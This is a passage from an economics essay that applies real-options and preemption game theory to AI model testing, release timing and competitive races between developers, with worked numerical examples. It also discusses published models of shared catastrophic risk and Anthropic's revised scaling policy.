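| Spend five years on repairs without testing | 1,240 |
| Test for a year, and repair only if the test fails | 1,335 |

A perfect test is worse than no test if repairs are impossible. One time in five, the test prevents a fatal launch, but this saves people only their ordinary 40 years, while a year's delay deprives 2.5 per cent of them of the chance of a very long life. If repairs are possible, the same test adds 95 years, because it shows when they are unnecessary. Someone who counted future generations would value the test even without repairs, since cancelling a fatal launch would leave humanity alive and free to try something else.

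Bostrom combines the two effects in one version of the model. The planner doesn't know whether the risk starts at 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five levels in between, and runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test one time in five, so the tests identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. In the first scenario, where research later slows to 5 per cent progress a year, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. If research slows only to 10 per cent, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk from 15 to 17 per cent.

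Tests can shorten the wait in Bostrom's model because the planner would be waiting anyway for research to reduce the risk, and can stop sooner after a series of passed tests. In Arrow and Fisher's model, where the planner has no reason to wait except to learn or to postpone a loss, the prospect of news never makes waiting less attractive. Planners gain from the tests in every scenario, but never by more than about 4 per cent, partly because the tests are so weak.

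People who propose a pause should therefore specify what researchers will do during it. If the purpose is to learn, they need a plan for what happens if a system fails its tests. If the purpose is to make systems safer, researchers need access to those systems and the staff and computing power to work on them. A regulator that turned the timing rule into a limit on the risk allowed each month would also have to estimate k, the speed of the safety work, and that estimate would be as open to dispute as the estimate of P.

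## When a rival can act first

In most of the examples so far, the decision-maker could wait as long as it liked because nobody else could take the opportunity away. AI developers can't count on that. Moonshot published Kimi K2 on the same day in July 2025 that OpenAI postponed gpt-oss. A firm that fears such a move may act sooner than it otherwise would, which economists call preemption. McDonald and Siegel treated the loss of an opportunity as a random event, but a rival watches what the firm does and plans around it.

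### Each firm moves just before the other

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms each deciding when to adopt a new technology. Frank Smets added fluctuating profits in 1991, and Dixit and Pindyck's book contains a simpler version in which neither firm is in the market at the start. Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, set out both versions.

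Suppose a project costs 1, with an interest rate of 4 per cent, volatility of 20 per cent and no expected growth. A firm with a protected right to invest does so when the project is worth 2. Now suppose two firms have the same opportunity. The first to invest, the leader, has the market to itself until the second, the follower, invests. After that, each earns half the profit. Let V be the project's value to a firm that stayed alone for ever.

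The follower's choice comes last, so it is the place to start. Once the leader has invested, nobody can preempt the follower, and it waits like a firm with a protected right. Its half of the market must be worth 2, so it enters when V reaches 4 and makes a profit of 1. The present value of 1 paid at that point is (V/4)², so the follower's value today is

F(V) = V²/16.

The leader pays 1 and gets V, but when V reaches 4 it loses half the market, which is then worth 2. Its value is

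L(V) = V − 1 − 2(V/4)² = V − 1 − V²/8.

| V | Leader's value | Follower's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 1.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.50 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If one firm planned to wait until V reached 2, the other could invest at 1.99 and get about 0.50 as leader instead of 0.25 as follower. The first firm, expecting this, would invest at 1.98. This undercutting continues as long as leading is worth more than following, and it stops at 1.33. Below that point, each firm would rather let the other go first. So one firm invests at 1.33 and the other at 4, and both positions are worth 0.11 when the first firm invests. Fudenberg and Tirole call this equality rent equalization. They showed that it holds for two firms but not generally for three or more.

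At V = 1.33, competition halves the value of the opportunity, from 0.44 for a protected right to 0.22 for the two rivals together. Half of the loss comes from investing too early, since the leader's project has an NPV of 0.33 before the follower enters, while a protected firm would keep a right worth 0.44. The other half is the present value of the follower's cost, which adds nothing to total profit because the follower only takes half of what the leader already had. These figures exclude any gains to customers from an earlier start and from competition.

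Some of the value of waiting survives competition. Allowing for the follower's later entry, the leader would break even at V = 1.17, but it waits until V = 1.33 because the second firm still gets something. Weeds (2000) points out in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* that if the first firm took everything, the value of delay would vanish and the NPV rule would be right.

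A firm can also wait longer when its rival has higher costs. By Huisman and colleagues' method, if the second firm's cost is 1.2, the first firm can wait until V reaches 1.73. If the second firm's cost is 1.31 or more, the first waits until V reaches 2, as if it had a protected right. Huisman and colleagues also found cases where an established firm gains when its own costs rise, because its rival then feels less pressure and delays an investment that would hurt the established firm.

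### When both want to lead at once

The calculation assumes that V starts low and climbs to 1.33. Sometimes a market opens with V already higher, say at 2. Leading is then worth 0.50 and following 0.25, but if both firms invest at once, each pays 1 for half of a project worth 2 and gains nothing.

Neither firm knows what the other will do. Huisman and colleagues show that in the symmetric equilibrium each firm invests with probability

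(L − F)/(L − M),

where M is the value of investing together. Here that is 0.25/0.50, or one half. If neither invests, they choose again immediately. One time in three both end up investing, which neither wanted, and each firm's expected value is 0.25, the same as following for certain.

Other economists assume that a coin toss decides who leads, which rules out this mistake. The assumption fits a trade fair where one firm holds its press conference first and the other can still change its plans, but not a case where both firms have to commit at the same time.

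### Rivals who hold back together

Weeds found that the threat of a race can also make firms wait longer than a firm with no rival would. In Weeds's model, two firms can each pay for a research project. An active project has a constant chance of success each year. The first firm to succeed wins a patent, and the other gets nothing. The patent's value fluctuates. Starting research therefore sets off a race without securing the patent.

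Once the leader has started research, it could win the patent at any time, so the follower's option to wait is worth less and it enters sooner. A firm that expects this response gains less from leading. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners, who stay in a pack for most of the race until one breaks away and everyone sprints.

The table applies Weeds's formulas to a project that costs 1 and has a 4 per cent chance of success each year, with interest at 4 per cent. It shows how much the patent must be worth before a firm starts.

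| Volatility | A firm with no rival | First firm to start, if they race | Both firms, if they hold back together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 7.5 | 3.8 | 11.2 |

At 20 per cent volatility, rivals can't sustain joint delay, because when the patent is worth 4, investing first is worth 0.52 and continuing to wait together is worth 0.44. At 40 per cent they can just sustain it, because investing first is worth slightly less than waiting even when the patent is worth about 6, where the temptation to invest first is greatest. According to Weeds, joint delay becomes more likely as volatility or the interest rate rises and as the yearly chance of success falls.

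Racing remains possible even then, because a firm that expects its rival to act early will want to act first. Fudenberg and Tirole think that if both firms prefer one equilibrium to all the others, it is the most reasonable one to expect. That is plausible for two firms that know each other's position well, but less so for several firms that don't.

Two firms that planned together would start one project first and add the other later. Rivals that hold back start later than this joint plan calls for, and they start both projects at the same time.

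Firms that already earn profits have another reason to hold back, since both may pay to invest without gaining customers. Huisman and colleagues give an example in which each firm's business is worth 0.25V before anyone adopts a new technology and 0.5V once both have. If only one has adopted, its business is worth 0.75V and its rival's 0.1V. With the earlier cost, interest rate and volatility, a race makes the first firm adopt at V = 2.22, where each firm is worth 0.42. If they could trust each other to wait until V reached 8, each would be worth 0.63 at V = 2.22. A firm whose rival could never adopt would do so at V = 4. Joint delay works here because adopting alone isn't quite profitable enough, but if the only adopter's business were worth more than 0.8V, one firm would adopt early.

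Rivals are likely to race to invest when the first mover gains a large advantage, and they may both delay when that advantage is small or brief. Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, expect races over patents, between incompatible technologies, and in industries where large producers have much lower costs. They expect delay where a firm gains when others invest too, as in telecommunications or a new recording format.

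The leader can also lose its advantage if its move reveals information. Huisman and colleagues consider a market that may turn out to be worthless, where the first entry reveals whether it is. Say entry costs 1 and the market has an even chance of being good. A good market pays the leader 3 and the follower 1.8. Leading is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and following is worth 0.5 × (1.8 − 1) = 0.4, because the follower enters only if the market is good. If a good market paid the follower 2.2 instead, following would be worth 0.6, and each firm would wait for the other to enter first.

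### Does uncertainty still delay investment?

Mason and Weeds show that volatility can delay investment much less for a firm in a race than for a firm with a protected right. The table shows the value of V at which the first firm invests, calculated from their formula with the cost and interest rate used earlier.

| Situation | Volatility 20% | Volatility 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Protected right | 2.00 | 3.73 |
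| Two rivals, who end up with half the profit each | 1.33 | 2.28 |
| Two rivals, and the first keeps three-quarters | 1.05 | 1.21 |

If the first firm to invest keeps three-quarters of the profit, it never waits once the project is worth twice its cost, no matter how volatile the market is. A firm with a protected right to invest has no such limit. Mason and Weeds also found cases in which more uncertainty makes the leader invest earlier, but the effect was small.

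Maioli (2005), in *The Impact of Market Structure and Irreversibility on Investment under Uncertainty*, tested this on 23 French manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1997. When prices became harder to predict, investment fell on average in the short run. In industries where a few firms had most of the sales, the effect was not significantly different from zero, and it was not negative even when much of their capital was hard to resell. Maioli suggests that a large firm may invest despite uncertainty for fear of losing market share.

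The result fits preemption but doesn't establish it. Maioli had figures for whole industries rather than firms, so one firm's haste and another's delay could cancel out. Large firms may also find it easier to borrow in uncertain times, and a few firms that dominate an industry don't necessarily race each other. If Weeds is right, some of them delay investing together, and uncertainty should affect their investment a great deal.

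### A rival in the release example

In the release example, publishing now is worth 11 to society. Waiting to learn whether the model is harmful is worth 14. Let p be the chance that a rival publishes first if the developer waits, and suppose to begin with that the rival's model is identical and appears almost at once. Society then gets the same 11 from the rival's release. Waiting is worth

14(1 − p) + 11p,

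which is 3(1 − p) more than publishing now. The gain shrinks as p grows but never becomes negative. "Somebody else will publish it anyway" is therefore no reason, from society's point of view, to publish first. If somebody does, society is where it would have been, and if nobody does, it gains 3.

This depends on the rival moving early. If the rival publishes just before the news arrives, society misses the 6 from the first period and still bears the risk, so it gets only 5. Waiting is then worth 14 − 9p, which is better than acting now only when p is below one-third.

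The developer has something else to lose. Suppose it counts all the benefits and harms to society but would also lose c by being second, perhaps because customers go elsewhere. It gains 3(1 − p) by waiting but expects to lose pc, so it waits only if

p < 3/(3 + c).

| Loss from being second (c) | Developer waits if the chance of a rival release is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 33% |
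| 12 | 20% |

Most of c is not a loss to society, because the customers one developer loses go to its rival. So even a developer that cares about the harm may publish too early.

The chance p also depends on what rivals expect. Suppose there are two such developers with c = 3, and nobody else can publish. If each is confident that the other will wait, both wait and gain 3. If each expects the other to publish, both publish, even though the models are the same in both cases.

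A hasty release is poor evidence of a race, because a developer that bears only a third of the harm would publish at once even with no competitor.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies the preemption game to an AI model that improves the longer its developer works on it. The first developer to release gets a larger share of the market. If each year's work closes 63 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect model and the discount rate is 10 per cent, a developer with no rival releases after 2.4 years. In Qi's example, a developer that gets 60 per cent of the market by being first releases after less than nine months, when the model is only about half as good as it could be. Qi concludes that competing firms release earlier than is best for society.

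Qi describes the paper as preliminary, and it is inconsistent about when the second developer releases: at the same time as the first in the general result, but much later in the example. The paper also assumes that more work always makes the model safer, so it doesn't cover a delay in which the developer learns nothing and fixes nothing.

### Would publishing first stop the rival?

A developer may believe that its rival is less careful. Suppose the rival's model has an even chance of being harmful instead of 0.3. A release by the rival is then worth only 6 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = 1 to society, and waiting is worth

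14(1 − p) + p = 14 − 13p.

Publishing first is better once p exceeds 3/13, or about 23 per cent. This is the most respectable argument for racing, because it doesn't depend on the developer's own profits. But it assumes that publishing first keeps the rival's model off the market.

Suppose instead that the rival publishes regardless of what the developer does, and that each model's benefits and harms are separate from the other's. The rival's results are then the same whether or not the developer waits, so they cancel out of the comparison, and waiting is better by 3 however high p is.

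The effects of the two models may also overlap. Suppose an early release adds a benefit of only 2 this period because people already have the rival's model, and suppose a second harmful model does no damage beyond the first. The developer's model then adds harm only if it is harmful and the rival's is not, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 and gives an expected harm of 4.5. Waiting is still better by 2.5.

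With open weights, the first release probably does not stop the second. A company that has already trained a model can publish it at little further cost, and a person who has downloaded one model can download another. Ordinary users may settle on the safer model, but someone who wants to do harm will look for the more dangerous one. The first release can even help the rival, which can study the weights and build on them.

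OpenAI released GPT-2 and gpt-oss after others had published similar models, which also suggests that releasing first doesn't stop rivals. We can't tell from two cases whether some company quietly dropped a release because a similar model was already out. But a developer that wants to justify an irreversible release by the harm it would prevent should be able to name the rival release it expects to stop.

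The argument for acting first is stronger for hosted access, because customers who have built products on one company's service are slow to switch. A careful provider that enters early may keep them from using a careless one.

### What developers say about their rivals

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that it dropped this pledge in favour of more flexible responses.

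In a passage of the new policy quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while more careful companies would no longer be in a position to study how to make AI safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

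The remark about weak protections resembles the case of the harmful rival and has the same gap. A careless developer that sets the pace when Anthropic pauses may also set it when Anthropic carries on, unless Anthropic's progress holds it back. Anthropic might hold it back by winning customers or showing regulators what is feasible, but the quoted passage includes neither argument.

The point about safety research is stronger. If researchers learn most from the most advanced systems, as Bostrom argues, a company that falls behind may become worse at making AI safe. In the example, that would make part of c a loss to society as well as to the developer. The size of that part depends on how far a pause would set the company back and whether it could do the research on its existing models.

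Qi calls the change the predictable result of a race. It fits the theory, but a company might also make such a change simply because its promise was expensive to keep. Anthropic continued to wait in at least one case, withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public less than two months later. It has revised the policy several times since, and the July 2026 version still includes an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

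A month before the change, Anthropic's Dario Amodei appeared with Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the forum's transcript, Amodei hoped that AI would help to cure cancer and warned of "immense and grave risks". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that when someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that and called it "better for the world", but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

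These answers fit the two developers who wait if they trust each other and publish if they don't. They also fit rivals in the ordinary preemption game, who lose half the value of the opportunity by racing and would both be better off with a binding agreement to share it. But neither man had to give anything up to answer this way. A company that intended to press ahead regardless could give the same answer, as long as it didn't expect all its competitors to stop.

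## Races in which a disaster would harm every competitor

In the races described so far, a firm that moves too early mainly reduces its own profits and its rival's. AI developers also fear a disaster that would ruin all of them, whichever one caused it. Economists who have modelled such races disagree about whether this danger makes developers careful, and whether a large enough danger would stop them altogether. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what a rival does when a developer holds back.

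### A disaster that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the disaster has no effect on the race. In the model, two states or firms compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people can. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. A success is worth V in total, and the follower gets a share S of it. A failure costs each competitor D, whoever deployed the system. The leader therefore expects

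L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower expects

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both formulas, so it drops out when a competitor compares leading with following. Leading is better than following when V is above the race threshold,

I/[(1 − 2S)π].

But a competitor expects to gain from deploying only when V is above the break-even threshold,

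[I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π].

Suppose deployment costs 10, succeeds with probability 0.8 and leaves the follower a tenth of the prize. The last column shows how large V must be for the two competitors to gain on balance, counting the damage to both.

| Damage to each competitor | Race threshold | Break-even threshold | Threshold for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 41.7 | 62.5 |
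| 1,000 | 15.6 | 291.7 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the range between the race threshold and the break-even threshold the "suicide region", because competitors there deploy even though they expect a loss. If V is 30 and the damage is 100, leading is worth −8.4 and following −17.6. If the damage is 1,000, leading is worth −188.4 and following −197.6. Leading is better by 9.2 in both cases, but both competitors would be better off if neither deployed. A larger disaster widens the region because it raises the break-even threshold without changing the race threshold.

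Tan contrasts this with the Cold War. A state that did not launch nuclear weapons first could expect to survive, because its ability to retaliate deterred the other side. Waiting was therefore worth about 0 instead of −(1 − π)D, and the prospect of a more destructive war made a first strike less attractive.

The size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability still matters a little because a disaster also destroys the prize. If the chance of success fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the race threshold would rise from 15.6 to 20.8. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that people survive, would not slow the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything. That prediction holds only if the warning doesn't change what competitors expect of each other.

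### What the cancellation assumes

Comparing L with F makes sense if a developer that holds back can expect its rival to deploy at once, with the same chance of disaster. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so the rival's acceleration is the default. But in Tan's model, the chance of success also rises with time spent on safety research, so deployment would be safer if both competitors waited. The comparison omits this possibility, and Tan leaves the value of waiting to future research.

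Suppose that V is 30 and that if both competitors wait a year, the chance of success rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and each is equally likely to lead. If damage is 100 and interest is ignored, each would expect −1.5 instead of the −8.4 from deploying now. A developer that waits therefore gains 6.9 if its rival also waits and loses 9.2 if its rival deploys at once. It should wait if the chance that its rival deploys immediately is below 43 per cent.

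| Damage to each competitor | Hold back if the chance that the rival deploys at once is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

So the damage matters a great deal unless the developer is almost certain that its rival won't wait.

The outlook in the suicide region also improves if both sides can really choose to hold back. With V at 30 and damage of 100, a developer that trusted its rival never to deploy would get 0 by holding back and −8.4 by deploying. Each developer does best by matching the other. This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, and restraint is stable as long as each side expects it from the other. If V is 50, deploying alone is worth 6 and following is worth −16. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each competitor gains by deploying whatever the other does, even though the two together lose 10, so trust would not be enough to sustain restraint.

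When V is 50, raising the damage from 100 to 1,000 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. A larger disaster therefore widens the range in which trust could stop the race, the same range Tan describes as the region of suicide. Tan says that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar result in 2025 but modelled the choice competitors face before a race begins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries racing to superintelligence, where the costs can exceed the benefits of winning, so self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

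The outcome also depends on whether two dangerous projects are more dangerous than one. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) examines this with a small game in which each of two developers can start a process of AI improving itself. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1 and gives both developers an expected loss of r. If the two risks add up and r is ¾, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer gains ¼ by starting whatever the other does. If the risks add up and r is 1½, neither starts. But if a second project makes a disaster no likelier, an r of 1½ produces a trust dilemma, because a developer whose rival has started already bears the whole risk and gains 1 by starting too. Tan's model is of this kind.

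### Believing oneself the safer developer

The damage cancels out only if both competitors have exactly the same chance of causing a disaster. Suppose the winner takes everything, and a developer thinks that its own system would succeed with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂. Leading is then better than following by

π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". With a cost of 10, damage of 100 and chances of 0.8 and 0.7, the premium is 10, which covers the cost. The developer would therefore rather deploy a worthless system than let its rival go first. A greater fear of disaster makes it race harder.

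If two AI developers are each convinced that they are 10 percentage points safer than the other, at least one is wrong, and its racing increases the danger it is trying to prevent. Tan quotes remarks by several leaders of AI companies as evidence that they reason this way.

Under the same formula, a careless developer has a reason to hold back. If its chance of success is 0.7 and its rival's is 0.8, its race threshold rises from 29 to 157 as the damage rises from 100 to 1,000. An honest comparison of safety records could therefore restrain one of the two competitors. The premium also assumes that leading keeps the rival's system out of use, which is doubtful for published weights, as discussed in the previous section. If the rival would otherwise wait, the premium disappears, because there is no reckless deployment to prevent.

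### When one firm's stop brings the other to a stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can react to each other's actions. Both develop a technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. The hazard rate depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. The danger comes only from developing the technology further, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep the profits from what they have built.

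Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped, and another year of development would permanently raise the firm's profits by 30 per cent but risk losing them all. The firm should continue while the hazard rate is below 30 per cent a year and stop when it reaches 30 per cent.

How much a firm gains from further progress depends on its rival's position. Fudenberg and Koh use this to set limits on how far the technology can go in any equilibrium. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it thought the rival was about to freeze.

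In one example, the firms divide a prize, and a firm's share rises as it pulls ahead. The hazard rate starts at 20 per cent a year and grows at a rate of 40 per cent a year. The prize grows by 30 per cent for each year of a firm's own development, and pulling ahead of a level rival adds another 50 per cent.

| Case | Development stops after | Chance of a disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| The firms always split the prize evenly | 1.0 years | 22% |
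| Lower limit with a contest for shares | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Upper limit with a contest for shares | 3.5 years | 78% |

Neither firm continues past the upper limit, because each can see what the other does. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then prefer to stop too, so neither needs to continue for fear of being left behind. If one firm stopped earlier, its rival would go on for a while to build up a lead. So in every equilibrium the firms either stop together at the upper limit or stop one after the other before it.

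A higher hazard rate shortens this race by lowering both limits. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion from Tan because a firm that holds back in their model can end the danger, while in Tan's it can only leave the decision to its rival. Their result is still not very reassuring, because at the upper limit each firm ignores the harm that its progress does to the other's profits, and in the example the firms stop only after running a 78 per cent risk.

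The result also depends on the danger ending when development does. Fudenberg and Koh consider a risk that persists after both firms have stopped, as it might if existing systems stayed dangerous. A firm then stops when its profit growth falls to

(yearly rise in the hazard rate)/(discount rate + hazard rate).

If the discount rate and the hazard rate are both 5 per cent and the hazard rate rises by 1 percentage point a year, a firm gains from continuing only if its profits grow by more than 10 per cent a year. If the hazard rate is already 20 per cent, the threshold is only 4 per cent, because the firm expects less future profit and so loses less when the hazard rises further. A firm whose profits grow by 6 per cent a year would therefore stop in the safer world and continue in the more dangerous one.

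### Slow news and distrust

A developer may not learn quickly that its rival has stopped, so Fudenberg and Koh model the news as arriving after a random delay. Suppose a year of a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 per cent, a year of its rival's progress lowers them by 25 per cent, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. Suppose also that the hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year of racing. The values below are multiples of a firm's current yearly profit.

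| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.0 |
| The firm stops, and its rival notices after a year on average | 4.7 |
| Both firms race for ever | 1.2 |
| The firm stops, and its rival never notices | 0.7 |

A firm does better by stopping alone than by racing forever if the average delay is less than 15 years. If the delay is longer, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although the firms could still coordinate on stopping. The limit is this high because the danger in this example is extreme. It falls to 7 years if the hazard rate is 0.6, and it is also lower if firms are more impatient or gain more from their own progress.

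Even with faster news, both firms may continue past the upper limit, because each would prefer to stop second and gain a lead during the delay before it learns that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that this extra development shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. When the delay is short, a firm can gain only a tiny lead by holding out, while both firms lose a lot for each month they continue.

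Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a kind that never stops. In the example, with an average delay of two years, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm believes the chance that its rival is willing to stop is below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, the firms may either stop together at once or race for ever. Above 17 per cent, a firm may be willing to stop first, and endless racing becomes unlikely. At 50 per cent, the probability that two willing firms race for ever is at most about 4 per cent.

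These thresholds are low because racing is nearly suicidal in the example. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1, every equilibrium ends in disaster unless each firm puts the chance at 38 per cent or more. Firms therefore need more trust to avoid disaster when the danger is moderate than when it is extreme.

Better monitoring can make things worse when trust is low. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, both can stop on an agreed date, because waiting to check would take too long. If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep going until it sees proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first is worth the risk only when the delay is below about 7 months. A partial improvement in monitoring could thus destroy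 an agreement that would have worked under either poorer or much better monitoring. At higher levels of trust, faster news helps.

### Pacing instead of stopping

Developers rarely stop for good, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can change speed at any time. The paper appeared the same month that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

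Two firms each choose a speed between zero and full speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability people know how to handle, advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate is positive even if both firms pause, because the models they have already built remain dangerous. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing with the safety threshold once they reach it.

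Let α be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's lowers them. The outcome depends on where the hazard rate of racing lies in relation to two cutoffs. (If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.)

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the current state keeps the firms on the threshold permanently.
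- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing instead of both keeping to the safe pace. If the hazard rate is below this cutoff, even the firms prefer the race. The upper cutoff is the growth that the leader gives up by slowing to the safe pace while its rival continues at full speed. If the hazard rate is above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't, because nobody is in danger until the rival catches up and passes the threshold.

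Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent, a year of its rival's progress lowers them by 10 per cent, and the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold.

| Speed of safety progress, as a share of full speed | Only racing if the yearly hazard rate is below | Only pacing if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 2% |

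Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by pacing themselves. But if the hazard is zero at the threshold and grows slowly with distance from it, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development. More patient firms are also more willing to pace themselves, but only if the danger grows as the race goes on.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone, because pacing works only if each expects the other to respond. The firms can also wait too long to start pacing. In the example, with safety progress at half speed, a hazard rate of 6 per cent and a discount rate of 15 per cent, two level firms will pause to let safety catch up only if this takes less than about 11 months. If they are further ahead of safety than that, the loss from pausing and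 the danger from existing models are too great, and they keep racing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a firm's new model only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the lag and keep it after its rival starts racing in response. With the same numbers, pacing is sustainable only if the lag is shorter than about two years. If the hazard rate is 5.2 per cent, barely above the lower cutoff, the lag must be shorter than about five months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is sustainable with any lag, though for any lag there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag.

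### When a laggard gambles

In the models so far, the competitors have been alike. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, considers a leading state and a laggard, either of which might use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the two sides are highly adversarial and the laggard is close behind, it is willing to cut corners on safety.

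Whether a laggard cuts corners depends on how much it would lose if its rival won and how much cutting corners would improve its chances. Suppose that winning is worth 20 to the laggard, and that cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 10 to 35 per cent but adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which it would lose 100. If it loses 10 when its rival wins, cutting corners has an expected benefit of 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 and an expected loss of 10, so the laggard waits to learn more. If it loses 40, the expected benefit rises to 0.25 × 60 = 15, and the laggard cuts corners. But if it is so far behind that cutting corners adds only 5 percentage points to its chance of winning, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 60 = 3, and it waits.

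In a hostile contest, therefore, the shared danger can fall if the laggard catches up, because it no longer has to gamble. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also warn of risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when each one becomes safer. If research halves the chance of disaster in the example, the moderately hostile laggard's expected loss falls from 10 to 5, less than the 7.5 it would gain. It now uses a technology it would otherwise have avoided, so the total chance of disaster rises from zero to 5 per cent. This happens only where competitors were holding back from the riskiest technologies. If they were already using them, the research makes everyone safer.

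### Prizes and the shared hazard

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a race comes from the prize for winning and how much from developers not bearing all the danger they create. In the model, three companies choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, during a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that reaches the end earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe caused by any one company destroys the stakes of all three.

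Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company accepts it. Under a common rule binding all three companies, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, equal to the monthly discount rate, would be enough. If each company counted only its third of the danger, it would need three times as much, or 0.75 points. If it counted all the danger its own research adds but competed for the prize, it would need 2.75 points. A company that competes and counts only its third of the danger needs three times 2.75, or about 8.3 points.

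In the main scenario, the companies race through the period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6 per cent. The prize is one of two forces behind this gap. Because the two multiply each other, the share explained by the prize depends on which force is removed first.

| Chance of catastrophe when racing | Prize's share of the gap, if removed first | Prize's share, if removed second | Average |
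|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At the lower level of danger, the shared hazard explains more of the gap on average than the prize does. The estimates rest on a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than company data. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose to spend half their computing power on capability research, as the scenario assumes, which partly builds in the prize's large role. No strength of contest produces that choice if the whole period would last less than about 13 months at full speed. The model also omits the companies' revenue from customers during the period.

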